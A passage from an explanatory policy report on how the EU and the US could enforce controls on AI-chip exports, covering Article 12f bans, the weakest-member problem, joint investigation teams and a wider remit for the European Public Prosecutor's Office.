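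The permit rule gives Malaysian customs a legal reason to hold a box, which officers in Frankfurt lack for the Viennese order. Malaysian officers still have to find the right box, and the shipment they intercepted in October 2026 was falsely described. Neither country's efforts kept it off BIS's November list of places that need a licence for AI chips. Other governments may conclude that they would gain little by cooperating, although BIS exempted some American-owned buyers there.

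The EU could require a similar permit at its outer border by adding more AI chips to its dual-use list, but the limits on internal licences would restrict its ability to require one for shipments to Vienna from elsewhere in the EU.

### Restricting exports to countries that help evasion

Since June 2023 the EU has also been able to act against a country instead of a company. Under Article 12f of its main regulation on trade with Russia, the Council can ban exports of particular goods to a non-EU country if there is a continuing and especially high risk that they will be re-exported to Russia. This is a last resort for cases where diplomacy and action against individual firms have failed, and all member governments must agree to it.

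The Commission waited until February 2026 to propose using it, for computer-controlled machine tools and radios, with Kyrgyzstan as the reported target. By then, public trade evidence had shown for more than two years that goods bound for Russia's neighbours in the Eurasian Economic Union never arrived.

Kyrgyzstan is in a customs union with Kazakhstan and Russia, so if the EU banned machine tool exports to Kyrgyzstan alone, a trader could order the tools for Kazakhstan and send them on by road. Washington would have the same problem with Austria. Kazakhstan's government might help prevent this to avoid a similar ban. Article 12f doesn't cover the Frankfurt order, because it applies only to countries outside the EU and only to trade that supplies Russia.

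### The weakest member

A smuggler who can start from any member state will choose the one least likely to catch him. If 26 EU members each caught 40% of diverted shipments and the last caught 5%, the average would be nearly 39%, but a careful smuggler would face a risk of 5%. Better enforcement in Germany would raise the average but achieve little. In practice, smugglers need warehouses, contacts and flights, so some would stay in Frankfurt even if another member were more lenient.

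A lenient judgment in one country can also block prosecution in a stricter one. Within the Schengen area, once one country has finally acquitted a person, or convicted and punished them, another generally can't try them for the same acts. If an Austrian court gave the buyer only a small fine, German prosecutors could not try him again for the same shipment. This rule does not bind the United States.

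Sharing licence refusals is the easiest remedy. Members already check one another's refusals through a common electronic system, but it includes American refusals only if Washington passes them on. If BIS told European authorities whenever it turned down a buyer in Vienna, they could watch for the same buyer applying to export servers to Asia. However, a refusal is not evidence of a crime, and a European government that treated it as such would soon face complaints from its own companies.

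Once a case has begun, German and Austrian prosecutors can form a joint investigation team, whose officers share evidence without a formal request for each document. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, helps set up and fund such teams, and American investigators can join by agreement. A joint team would suit the Chinese version of the Frankfurt case, with invoices in one country and servers in another. Both countries would need an offence to investigate, so the team could not investigate a sale that ended in Vienna.

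The most ambitious proposal is to give such cases to the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which could take up a case that a national office had neglected. The office now handles crimes against the EU budget, according to the Council of the EU's *European Public Prosecutor's Office* (2026). In September 2026 the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, suggested letting it also prosecute people and companies that help Russia evade sanctions, according to BlackSeaNews' *ЗМІ*, a Ukrainian report that drew on Politico. Her proposal would have to be extended to cover chip exports to China.

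Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, was open to a wider role for the office but doubted that a lack of legal powers was the main problem. He told a news agency in June that the EU was weaker at gathering information and monitoring compliance, according to BlackSeaNews' *В Европарламенте допустили расширение полномочий Европейской прокуратуры в сфере санкций*. The Frankfurt case fits his view, since it began only because a server broke down. The EU's national leaders would also have to agree unanimously to extend the office's remit, so a government reluctant to prosecute its own exporters could block the change.
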